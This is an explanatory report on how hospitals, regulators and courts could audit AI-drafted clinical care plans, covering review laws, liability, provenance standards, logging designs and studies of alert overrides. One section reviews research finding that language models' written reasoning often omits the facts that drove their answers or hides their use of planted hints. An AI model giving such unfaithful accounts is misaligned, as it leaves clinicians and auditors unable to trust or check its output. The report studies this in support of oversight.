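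The logging rules leave gaps as well. Article 12 describes the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, without prescribing that a clinical system keep each prompt and draft. Six months is also short for a retrospective audit. If the patient's lawyer wrote to the hospital a year after discharge, a hospital that had kept its logs for only the minimum period would have nothing to produce, unless other law required it to keep them longer. (How software can encode the origin of each statement is a technical matter that the Act leaves to standards and developers.)

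### States that make review a condition

Texas and Illinois passed laws in 2025 that place duties directly on clinicians. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets a health care practitioner use AI to recommend a diagnosis or a course of treatment from the patient's medical record. To do so, the practitioner must act within the scope of their licence and review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI in this way. Texas House Bill 149, which took effect in January 2026, requires providers who use AI in a patient's care to tell the patient.

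If the heart failure patient were discharged from a Texas hospital, state law would require the physician to review the whole AI-generated plan, including both the harmless sodium limit and the metformin. The law doesn't define how a practitioner proves the review, and the record may contain only a signature.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, has a narrower scope: therapy and psychotherapy. Licensed professionals must review and approve any therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans that AI generates. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients, and a violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000. The Act covers a treatment plan for depression but would not cover a heart failure patient's discharge plan.

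Both states turn a professional expectation into a legal duty, so regulators can enforce it before anyone is hurt. But a log showing that a plan was opened at 10:02 and signed at 10:03 would leave an inspector about as unsure whether the physician checked the plan as a signature alone would. One minute may be too short to check eight items, or the physician may have already checked them at the bedside.

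### Liability for accepting and for overriding

In a US malpractice suit, a patient generally has to prove that the clinician fell below the standard of care (roughly, what a reasonably competent clinician would have done) and that this caused the injury. Signing a plan without reading it is bad practice, but a patient can't win a claim on that alone if the plan was sound or did no harm.

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen classified cases by whether the software recommended standard care, whether its recommendation was right for the patient, and whether the physician followed it. Four of the eight combinations end in injury, and the physician is probably liable in only two of those. The table applies their scheme to the heart failure patient, using some invented recommendations.

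| Software's recommendation | Physician's response | Result for the patient | Probable liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and right: test potassium within a week | Deletes it | Dangerously high potassium goes unnoticed | Yes |
| Standard but wrong for her: the usual spironolactone dose, with monitoring | Accepts it | A rare reaction that nobody could foresee | No |
| Non-standard but right: an unusual dose that would have suited her better | Gives the usual dose | A worse outcome | No |
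| Non-standard and wrong: start metformin at an eGFR of 38 | Accepts it | Lactic acidosis | Yes |

Under this analysis, physicians are safest following the standard of care, whatever the software recommends. Price and his colleagues worried that this would encourage physicians to use AI only to confirm what they already intended to do, and so lose its benefit when its recommendation is better than their own plan. The standard of care can change as more clinicians rely on such tools.

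Real cases would be less tidy than the table. A drug label is usually evidence of the standard of care but not conclusive, so expert witnesses could argue about the metformin, perhaps pointing to countries that allow it at her level of kidney function. The table also has no row for the omitted potassium test, because the software made no recommendation for the physician to accept or reject. The court would still ask whether a competent physician starting a patient on spironolactone would have ordered the test, and the software's failure to mention it would be a weak defense.

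There are few rulings to confirm any of this. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) therefore draws largely on suits over older kinds of software. Hospitals can be liable for their employees' negligence and for poor choices of equipment. US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, which makes claims against developers harder. In Europe, a new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court can presume under the directive that the product was defective. A developer that discarded its logs could face this presumption.

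### How mock jurors judge the physician

Juries decide many US malpractice trials, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios. In every scenario, an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

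When the software had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting its advice than for rejecting it, which agrees with the legal analysis. When the software had recommended non-standard care, a physician who rejected it and gave standard treatment gained no comparable protection, but Price and his colleagues would have expected that physician to be safe. Lay jurors may give the software's advice more weight than legal doctrine does, although a short written scenario lacks the expert testimony, instructions and group deliberation of a trial.

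In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested a situation closer to an ignored warning. Participants read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Although the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions of the brain-bleed case, about 73% of participants sided with the patient when AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. Telling participants how often the software raised false alarms could weaken this effect.

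If a patient is harmed after a reviewer dismisses an alert about the care plan, the stored alert would probably count against the reviewer. A record of the alert's high false-alarm rate might help explain the dismissal, as might a short reason entered at the time, such as "potassium test already booked with family doctor". Although these records can protect a careful reviewer, the prospect of litigation may tempt hospitals to keep fewer of them.

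### Access logs in malpractice suits

Lawyers already use EHR access logs to test what clinicians claim to have done. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ordered a Brooklyn hospital to hand over the audit trail for the period just after a patient's surgery. The court considered it relevant to his care, and the hospital had not shown that the request was improper or too burdensome. In an earlier New York case, *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* (2016), the court also granted access to an audit trail. That suit concerned emergency care, and the attending physician's involvement was in question.

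Both rulings concerned what the hospital had to disclose. Neither involved AI or concluded from the log that a physician had failed to review anything. But a physician who testifies that they checked the kidney results before signing would face a difficult question if the log had no record of it.

The inference is weaker in the physician's favour, because opening a page does not prove that the physician read it. An entry may also be missing because a colleague read the result aloud, or because the drafting tool displayed it on its own screen without logging the view. The second explanation matters more with AI-generated plans. If the eGFR appears beside the metformin line, the reviewer does not need to open the laboratory page, and only the drafting tool's own log could show what was on the screen.

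### Review times in the insurer cases

The best-known disputes about rushed human review concern whether health insurers pay for care. The reviewers were not signing care plans, but the disputes show what happens when someone compares the formal claim that "a physician reviewed this" with records of how long the review took.

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna that compared diagnoses with the tests and procedures the company considered acceptable for them. It passed mismatches to company physicians, who could reject them in batches. The reporters found from internal documents that physicians had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular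 request, but it is too short for the physicians to have opened many patient files.

Cigna disputed the account. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and sped up payment for common low-cost services, and that the checks took place after patients had received care. Patients sued in California in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, alleging that the company had denied claims without the individual medical review their plans required. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue. The judge considered only whether the allegations, if true, could support a legal claim, and did not decide whether Cigna's physicians had failed to review anything.

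UnitedHealth's naviHealth subsidiary used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need to stay in nursing homes and other facilities after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in 2023, families allege that the insurer used these estimates to override treating physicians and cut off payment for older patients. They also allege an error rate of 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Few patients appeal, and those who do may have stronger cases, so that figure can't be used as the error rate for all the program's predictions. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide for planning care.

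The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set employees a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the program's prediction. If that is right, staff were formally allowed to depart from the prediction but had a strong reason not to. A record of their decisions would show close agreement with the software, and an auditor who didn't know about the target might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

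In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but it let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. Those claims depend on the insurer's own documents, which told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the coverage decisions. Evidence is still needed to establish whether people at UnitedHealth actually made those decisions or did so only in name.

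## What a technical audit record can and cannot hold

To tell whether a person made a decision or only signed it, an auditor needs to know what the software proposed, what the person could see and what the person changed. A signed care plan alone shows none of this. *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft guide from the international health data standards organisation HL7, describes how to mark the plan itself. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate log, MedLog, with an entry for each time a model runs.

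### Labelling a plan that AI has influenced

FHIR is HL7's standard for exchanging health data as structured units called resources. A laboratory result is an Observation resource, and a care plan is a CarePlan resource. The guide only gives software a common way to report that AI was involved and, if needed, how. In the January 2026 version, HL7 said it did not intend to endorse or reject any AI system or its output.

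The basic step is to label every resource that AI has influenced in any way. When software saves the resource, it adds the code AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted", to the resource's security field. Every resource has this field in the same place, so a receiving system can check for the label without knowing the resource's type. The label shows that AI produced or changed at least part of the content, but not how much AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result.

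Software can also label individual elements. In the heart failure patient's plan, it could label the metformin order without labeling a cardiology appointment that a ward clerk had entered.

For more detail, the software creates a Provenance resource, which connects the plan to its origins:

- the output, which can be a whole resource or a single element of one, and when the AI produced it
- the AI system, with its maker and version
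- the people and other systems involved, such as a clinician who verified the output
- the inputs, including the prompt, the patient data and any guidelines
- the model card, which is the developer's description of the model

In HL7's worked example, an AI system receives a patient summary, a laboratory result, a care plan template and a prompt. It produces a follow-up CarePlan and an interpretation of a laboratory result. A single Provenance resource covers both outputs. It records the AI system as author and a human as verifier, and links the prompt to the clinician who supplied it.

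Hospitals could also follow these links in the other direction, from a model or prompt to the data it influenced. Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026), a software company's account of a meeting with people who work on the guide, lists this among the intended uses. If a developer finds a fault in a model or prompt, a hospital could use the links to decide which patients to check first.

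In the July 28, 2026 copy of the guide, HL7 strongly recommended both the label and Provenance but did not require the label. By September 20, HL7 had made the label mandatory on every AI-influenced resource and kept Provenance optional. John Moehrke, who works on the guide, had argued in August that without a label, systems would always have to search for Provenance to find out whether AI was involved. That is a good reason to require the label. But a plan with only the label now meets the guide, and an auditor could not identify from it the model or the kidney result behind the metformin order.

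The guide has not moved beyond ballot, HL7's stage of voting and comment. In August the team was still working through the comments. Health Samurai reports that the team was aiming to publish the guide as a standard for trial use and had not ruled out another ballot. The September working copy was still marked as a ballot version.

Malte Sussdorff, a German developer, has built the draft into a product that already runs in two practices with about ten doctors. His software transcribes speech, replaces identifying details, and has a language model suggest entries for the record. A doctor approves the entries before the software saves them with their Provenance. He is adding an "AI assisted" mark beside each such entry that doctors can click to see the details.

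HL7's guide doesn't yet cover chains of AI steps like this one, so Sussdorff's team saves the transcript separately with its own Provenance entry. Care plan software that summarises the record and then drafts from the summary would need to save the summary in the same way. If the summary omitted the latest eGFR, a single Provenance entry for the finished plan would not show where the value was lost.

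The record can also miss deleted lines, because Provenance describes data that a system has saved. If the reviewer deletes the metformin before the software saves the plan, there is no saved entry to attach the label or the history to.

### An entry for each run of the model

MedLog starts from the model's activity instead of the finished plan, so it can record a draft that nobody accepted. Noori and colleagues modelled it on syslog, the protocol that computers use to report events to a central log. They point out that EHR access logs do not capture the use of AI models. A MedLog record has nine fields:

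1. **Header:** the time, the server and an identifier for the event
2. **Model:** the model and its version
3. **User:** the person or program that started the run
4. **Target:** the patient or other subject of the output
5. **Inputs:** the prompt, instructions and data, or a pointer to them
6. **Internal artifacts:** retrieved passages, the model's written reasoning and estimates of uncertainty (optional)
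7. **Outputs:** what the software produced for a patient or clinician to see
8. **Outcomes:** what clinicians did and what happened to the patient, where known
9. **Feedback:** users' ratings and comments

The software sends these fields in stages. It sends the inputs and model version when the run starts, so a record exists even if the model fails. Later messages carry the same identifier and add the output, comments and outcome. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification*, an early technical version, has write-once entries and a separate type of entry for content shown to a human. It links entries from the same run and allows an entry to refer to an earlier one it expands on. If the heart failure patient came back on day ten with high potassium, the hospital could attach that result to the run that drafted her plan.

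A hospital may not want to keep every detail of every run. Noori and colleagues suggest recording everything during pilots and after major updates, then either sampling runs or recording in detail when something signals a risk. They acknowledge that selecting cases by risk favours those that already look unusual and can miss slow failures or long-term automation bias. A plan that a physician signs without reading may look ordinary, so finding such plans also requires a random sample of ordinary cases. Even complete logging would not show that a clinician had pasted the discharge notes into a chatbot on a personal phone.

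Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four places:

| Place | What the software did | Patients | Records | What the log revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of circulatory or respiratory failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 | Risk scores fell as laboratory results grew old |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicted severe tetanus from a pulse sensor | 15 | 3,406 | Alerts stayed frequent while patients recovered |
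| San Diego | Answered questions for a report on the quality of sepsis care | 60 | 3,766 | Answers varied more when notes needed interpretation |
| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | Predictions got worse in severe weather |

None of the pilots concerned care plans. Only the one in San Diego used a language model, and its output went into a quality report instead of a patient's treatment. The pilots show that hospitals can log AI on a large scale, but not that the log would help anyone reconstruct how a care plan was produced. Noori and colleagues leave the logging of generative AI and of systems that carry out tasks in several steps to future work.

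The Bern result is the most relevant to the heart failure patient. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average risk score was 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was under two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Clinicians could have found the low score reassuring, although it reflected old data and not a healthier patient. The researchers could see this pattern because their records included the age of each laboratory value. A care plan log likewise needs both the eGFR value and its date.

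### Recording the sources behind a recommendation

*An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) describes a system that would log the medical evidence as well as the patient's data. The software translates the terms in a clinician's question into standard medical concepts, so that "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" lead to the same guidelines. It then searches a curated library in which every document has a date, a source and a grade for the strength of its evidence. A language model writes a referenced answer from the retrieved passages, and a second program checks that the cited text supports the answer before the clinician sees it.

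The software logs each step. An entry contains the time, the user, the session, the question, the patient data the software used, the documents it retrieved, the chain of inference and an identifier for the final answer. The software also logs changes to its document library. If a hospital replaced the American metformin label with Australian guidance in March, an auditor could tell which document the software had used for a plan in February.

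This is a design on paper, as Alu and Oluwadare stress. Nobody has built or tested it, and they list wrongly attributed citations among its main technical risks. References are also attached to claims in the text, so the design would not by itself reveal a missing potassium test. (Whether source links make reviewers better at checking is a question for trials.)

### The record of one metformin order

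Suppose the software supplied the patient's older eGFR of 52 from the spring, and the reviewer noticed, deleted the metformin and added the missing blood test. The table shows what a full record of those events might contain. The times and version numbers are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Data retrieved | Medicines list, discharge notes, eGFR of 52 from April 9 | What did the software take from the chart? |
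| Kidney result in the prompt | 52; the current value of 38 is absent | Did the model have the right number? |
| Guidance retrieved | Metformin label, 2025 version, dosing section | Which country's rule did the software have? |
| Model version | Drafting model 4.2, prompt template 17 | Which other patients' plans came from the same version? |
| Draft | "Start metformin 500 mg twice a day with meals" | What did the software propose before anyone changed it? |
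| Display | Metformin line with "eGFR 52 (April)" beside it | What could the reviewer see without searching? |
| EHR access log | Reviewer opened the laboratory results at 10:41 | Did the reviewer have access to the current value before deciding? |
| Edit | Metformin deleted at 10:42; potassium and kidney tests added for day six at 10:43 | Who changed what? |
| Reason | "eGFR now 38, too low to start" | Did the override correct an error? |
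| Signature | Reviewer's name, 10:44, final version of the plan | Who took responsibility, and for which text? |

An auditor can use this record to trace the error to data selection. The US label does not advise against starting metformin at an eGFR of 52, so the developer should first find out why the software selected an old result.

No single system described here would hold all of this in a standard form. HL7's Provenance can record the data, prompt, model and reviewer, but the guide doesn't specify recording the reviewer's reason or what was on the screen. MedLog has fields for displayed output and comments, and the record of the laboratory page view comes from the EHR. An auditor would have to match the records from all three by patient and time. If the systems' clocks differed by two minutes, the reviewer might appear to have deleted the metformin before looking at the kidney result.

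A recorded reason can help explain a clinician's decision in a way that the edit alone cannot. In the Vietnamese pilot, the log classed each alert as "handled" or "ignored", and clinicians ignored more alerts in patients with the most severe tetanus. Noori and colleagues suggest that this could reflect fatigue, uncertainty about what an alert meant, or deterioration that was already obvious. These explanations could not be distinguished from the counts. A short typed reason might help, although one written in a hurry may reveal little.

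If the reviewer had instead signed the draft unchanged, the entries for the edit and the reason would be empty, and potassium would not appear anywhere in the record. To find the omission, an auditor would have to compare the spironolactone order with a list of the tests the drug requires.

### What a verifier's name and a page view can show

HL7's example records a human verifier. In its July guidance, HL7 suggests that a later user may be able to rely on AI output "with less scrutiny" if a person has verified it. That holds only if the person checked the output carefully, which the entry can't show. The home nurse, or the software that drafts the next plan, might treat an unchecked order as confirmed.

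A system could ask the reviewer to confirm each of the eight items separately. The auditor would then have eight entries instead of one, but each would still record only a click.

EHR access logs offer some independent evidence. In *Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery*, Eberhard, Apathy and Johnson (2026) write that a single row may contain the time, the user and their role, the patient, the action, the item opened and the workstation. In their example, an emergency physician opens a brain scan result at 07:42, six minutes after a stroke alert. The row could reflect a shift of attention, a step in the diagnosis or a response to new information. Researchers infer its meaning from the rows around it.

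*Autoregressive Language Models For Estimating the Entropy of Epic EHR Audit Logs* (2023) noted that there were no standard measures of work activity based on EHR audit logs, and that researchers spent considerable effort designing and validating their own.

Logged time on a page is a poor measure of attention because it can make a distracted physician look more careful than an attentive one. One physician might leave the laboratory results open for three minutes while answering the phone, and another might find the eGFR of 38 in two seconds because they know where to look.

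Eberhard and colleagues distinguish between studying how a system of care works and judging individuals. They consider it high-risk to use access logs for performance assessment, discipline or productivity scores, and say these uses require separate justification and oversight. A hospital could still learn a good deal from ward-level data. If most reviewers signed plans containing metformin without opening the laboratory results, the hospital could show the current eGFR beside the order without judging individual reviewers.

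### Running the model again

An auditor with the stored prompt and the same model version may be unable to reproduce the draft. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can lead to different advice.

In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) gave four short hospital cases to six AI systems available in early 2025. Each case ended in a yes-or-no decision, and each system received it five times in fresh sessions. Sometimes a system gave one recommendation in three runs and the opposite in the other two. The researchers chose these decisions because clinicians also disagree on them, such as when to restart a blood thinner after a bleed.

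One case concerned a man with chronic kidney disease who wanted to go home after pneumonia, although his creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, had risen since the day before. Three systems mostly recommended discharge and three mostly recommended waiting. Four of the six gave the same answer every time, and the other two changed once each. Google's Gemini was one of the four, even though it repeatedly misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury, so reproducing an answer doesn't show that it was right.

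Other results suggest less variation. In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, a study of treatment decisions for real heart patients, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 gave the same recommendation for the same patient over ten runs, while smaller models gave conflicting ones. In the San Diego pilot, repeated answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was close to 99% when the model looked up where a patient had gone after discharge, but 86.4% when it identified an infection from free-text notes. These models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones. The type of question probably still matters. A metformin order has a clear threshold under the US label, whereas the starting dose of spironolactone leaves more room for judgement.

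The software needs to save the draft when it first appears because a rerun can't establish what happened in the original run. Repeated runs can, however, show how strongly the kidney result affected the order. An auditor could run the stored prompt 50 times with an eGFR of 52 and 50 times with 38, then compare the resulting orders. This only works if the developer still offers the old model version.

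### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, before giving an answer. MedLog can store these steps among the internal artifacts. Alu and Oluwadare go further and expect their log to show an auditor exactly how the system combined the facts. Research on written reasoning casts doubt on this.

Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave models 100 questions from medical licensing exams and asked for an answer with reasoning. They blanked out one step at a time and ran the model again. If the answer changed, they counted the step as a cause of the original answer. According to the review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), only about 10% of the steps counted as causes, and removing a step improved the answer about as often as it worsened it. The experiment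 was small and used only multiple-choice questions. Removing one step at a time also understates the role of reasoning that appears in two steps, because the model can reach the same answer from either one.

A model's explanation can also leave out the fact that most influenced its answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measured how much each fact in a medical exam question affected the answer, then compared this with how often the explanations mentioned that fact. In one question, the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on the answers of Anthropic's Claude, but the explanations never mentioned it.

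Outside medicine, researchers have planted hints in questions to test whether models report using them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason at length reported using such hints less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which reasoning models' explanations were still substantially more faithful than those of models without such training, although it tested only one kind of hint.

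For the metformin order, the stored reasoning might read "kidney function adequate, so metformin is appropriate". An auditor should treat that as a lead. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tests explanations in clinical decision support by deleting a concept from the case and checking whether the answer changes. An auditor could delete the kidney result (eGFR) in the same way. If the model ordered metformin just as often without it, the stated reason probably did not drive the order. The retrieved data and the prompt are firmer evidence because they show what the model received, whether or not its explanation is faithful.

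### Storage and privacy

Detailed records need a lot of storage. Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog would produce gigabytes to terabytes a day per hospital. The Bern software ran every five minutes and created more than 1,000 records per patient on average. A care plan tool would run far less often, but each entry might include a long prompt with much of the patient's history.

In its July copy, HL7 warned that recording the full process is very verbose and may not be justified beyond a model's initial use, but faults can appear years after launch. In 2020, Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, trained a model to predict which patients would need hospital care. In March 2023 its laboratories switched to a new kit for one blood test, and the values gradually shifted. Noori and colleagues report that Clalit's monitoring detected the change that summer. Nobody had altered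 the model itself. In a simulation, the shift had only small effects on most patients' risk scores, but a similar change in kidney results could matter more for a metformin order. A hospital that had stopped recording inputs after the first few months would find such a fault much harder to trace.

A log can store pointers to the chart, as the Bern pilot did, to save space and limit copies of patient data. A pointer to a laboratory result has to lead to the result as it stood when the model ran, even if the laboratory later corrects it.

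Noori and colleagues suggest keeping AI output in the EHR and only pointers to it in MedLog, which would leave the log outside the records that patients can normally request under HIPAA. They also want patients to be able to download an account of AI's part in their care, but a hospital that kept the log separate would have to offer that account voluntarily.

The log is also sensitive for clinicians and developers. It records some of what clinicians do, and large numbers of stored inputs and outputs could help someone copy a developer's model or reconstruct its prompts. Hospitals therefore need to restrict who can read the log, and developers may resist detailed logging unless they have some protection. How long a hospital must keep the log depends partly on the law.

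### Protecting the record from later changes

After a patient comes to harm, someone may be tempted to alter the record. Write-once entries make this harder because software can add a correction but can't overwrite the original. Alu and Oluwadare would also use hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Changing even one character of the data almost certainly changes the hash. In their design, patient data stay in the hospital's secure storage, while a ledger shared among authorised institutions holds the hash of each log entry. An auditor can recalculate an entry's hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

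The protection depends on who controls the ledger. If the hospital runs every copy, it could replace both the entry and the hash, so someone else should hold at least one copy. Hashing alone may also not keep a result private. An eGFR has so few plausible values that someone could hash each one until a code matched, unless the system mixes in secret random data before hashing. The hospital still has to keep the original kidney result because an auditor can't read it from the hash.

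A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the entry since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was accurate when written. If the drafting tool logged the current eGFR of 38 but showed the reviewer 52, the hash would still match, and the record would wrongly suggest that the reviewer had seen 38.

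## What records of overrides show

Secure storage can keep an override record unaltered, but an auditor still has to work out whether the clinician was right. Medicine's longest-running override records come from medication alerts. When a clinician orders a drug, the prescribing software checks the order against the patient's allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function, and displays a warning if it finds a conflict. The clinician can accept the alert by cancelling or changing the order, or override it and place the order anyway. Many systems ask for a reason when a clinician overrides an alert.

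Studies of alert overrides can't predict how often reviewers will change AI-generated care plans. An alert usually interrupts the clinician and requires a response, whereas a line in a drafted plan takes effect if the reviewer does nothing. An alert also concerns a decision the clinician has already made, while the reviewer of a plan is judging the software's decision. The studies do show how much an auditor can learn from override counts and from the reasons clinicians enter.

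### How often clinicians override alerts

Most of the research concerns drug interaction alerts, which warn that two medicines may be harmful together. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis of 16 studies, found that physicians overrode 90% of these alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a non-peer-reviewed preprint covering 44 studies, found a pooled rate of 79.8%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. In the 2024 analysis, chance explained almost none of the variation between studies, so neither average is a good guide to the rate at a particular hospital.

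Override rates for allergy alerts can be even higher. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 alerts in 2023. They overrode 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening reactions, almost the same share as for milder ones.

The usual explanation for a high override rate is alert fatigue, in which clinicians dismiss alerts because there are too many or because they are irrelevant. Ray and Wilson (2026), who examined earlier systematic reviews, say that the criteria for deciding when alert fatigue is present are poorly defined. A high override rate could also mean that clinicians were right to dismiss most of the alerts.

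### How many overrides were appropriate

Researchers judge whether an override was appropriate by having pharmacists or physicians read the patient's chart and apply criteria agreed in advance. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) compared 23 studies and found that the share of overrides reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The share varied widely even for a single type of alert.

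| Type of alert | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4% to 100% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27% to 87.5% |
| Drugs risky for older people | 14.3% to 57% |

Reviewers within each study usually agreed closely, so most of the spread probably comes from differences in the alerts, the patients and the criteria. The newer review by O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread for interaction alerts, with the share of inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to over 90%.

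Override rates for kidney alerts indicate little about whether the overrides were appropriate. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts, and reviewers judged 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate. In an intensive care study that Poly and colleagues include, clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, but reviewers judged 87.5% of the overrides they examined appropriate. About half of those overrides concerned electrolytes such as potassium chloride, for which the warnings had little clinical importance.

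Most of the appropriate overrides in the outpatient study involved kidney function that had temporarily dropped or fluctuated below the threshold for a drug such as metformin. The heart failure patient's eGFR was 52 in the spring and 38 when she left hospital, and acute illness can lower it temporarily. An auditor reviewing a physician's dismissal of a kidney warning for her would therefore need the whole series of results, not just the latest.

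In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, only 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often override, so the share among all alerts may be higher. If most alerts are irrelevant, a clinician who dismisses all of them will usually be right but will miss the few that matter.

### Harm after inappropriate overrides

Few studies check whether an override harmed the patient. Of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, only five assessed clinical outcomes. Poly and colleagues also found five such studies, all of which reported more adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine) after inappropriate overrides.

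Wong, Amato and Seger (2017), in *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*, reviewed more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care and identified only seven adverse drug events. These were more likely when the override was inappropriate. A later study of six intensive care units counted 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Nearly all the events in the later study were possible rather than proven drug effects, and most were changes on an electrocardiogram.

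Neither study can establish that the override caused the harm. Sicker patients take more drugs, set off more alerts and are more likely to deteriorate for other reasons. The later study adjusted for severity of illness and still found a strong association, but clinicians and researchers may disagree about which risks were worth taking.

### Whether the recorded reason matched the chart

An override that was sensible when the clinician made it can become unsafe if nobody does what the clinician promised. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) tested this in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Prescribers overrode 60% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts over three years, even though the practices had already refined their alert rules to reduce false alarms.

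The researchers randomly sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, 496 in all. They judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate after an initial screening of the drug combinations. They then read the charts for those 338 to see whether the clinician had carried out the intended action.

| Reason the prescriber chose | Overrides checked | Chart matched the reason |
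|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (35.5%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (80.8%) |

"Will monitor" was the most common reason prescribers gave for overriding an alert, and the least reliable. In nearly two-thirds of these overrides, the prescriber did not order the relevant test within a set period, such as two weeks for a digoxin level, although the alert screen let them order follow-up tests. Slight and colleagues studied only the most frequent overriders, so prescribers who override less often may follow through more reliably.

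The heart failure patient could easily become one of these cases. Her prescribing software may warn that spironolactone and ramipril together can raise potassium. If her physician overrides the warning by selecting "will monitor", the reason is medically sound, but the plan still lacks the blood test. An auditor who counted that reason as evidence of monitoring would wrongly record that her potassium was being checked.

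Clinicians managing long-term conditions also override alerts with a promise to act later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about treating high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease, which is closer to a care plan than most medication alerts are. Clinicians overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it fired. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These entries may describe careful practice, but a reviewer needs a later measurement, note or order to confirm that the clinician followed through.

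Charts can also contain better reasons than the override box. In 80 of Slight and colleagues' cases, the prescriber chose "other" and gave no explanation. Reviewers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of these cases, and in 47 the patient had previously received the two drugs together.

### Why compulsory reason boxes produce filler

In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) compared override menus at ten US sites. The sites displayed about 3.1 million interaction alerts in total in 2016, and clinicians overrode 91% of them. The menus contained 177 different reasons in total, with three to 100 on each. Seven sites offered reasons unrelated to drug interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", often because they used one menu for every type of alert. Clinicians chose irrelevant reasons almost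 85,000 times.

Two of the ten sites required a reason for every override. At the other eight, clinicians gave one for between 8% and 82% of overrides. When a reason is required, the software can only check that the field isn't empty. A clinician who wants to finish an order has a strong incentive to pick the first option or type a single letter, and perhaps nobody will ever read the entry.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.2 million alert overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh. Physicians had to choose a reason from a menu each time they overrode an alert, and then saw a prompt for free text. In 43% of overrides, the recorded reason was "physician approved override", which only restates that an override took place. In another 38%, the physician picked the menu entry "no overridden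 reason selected". Physicians typed something in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

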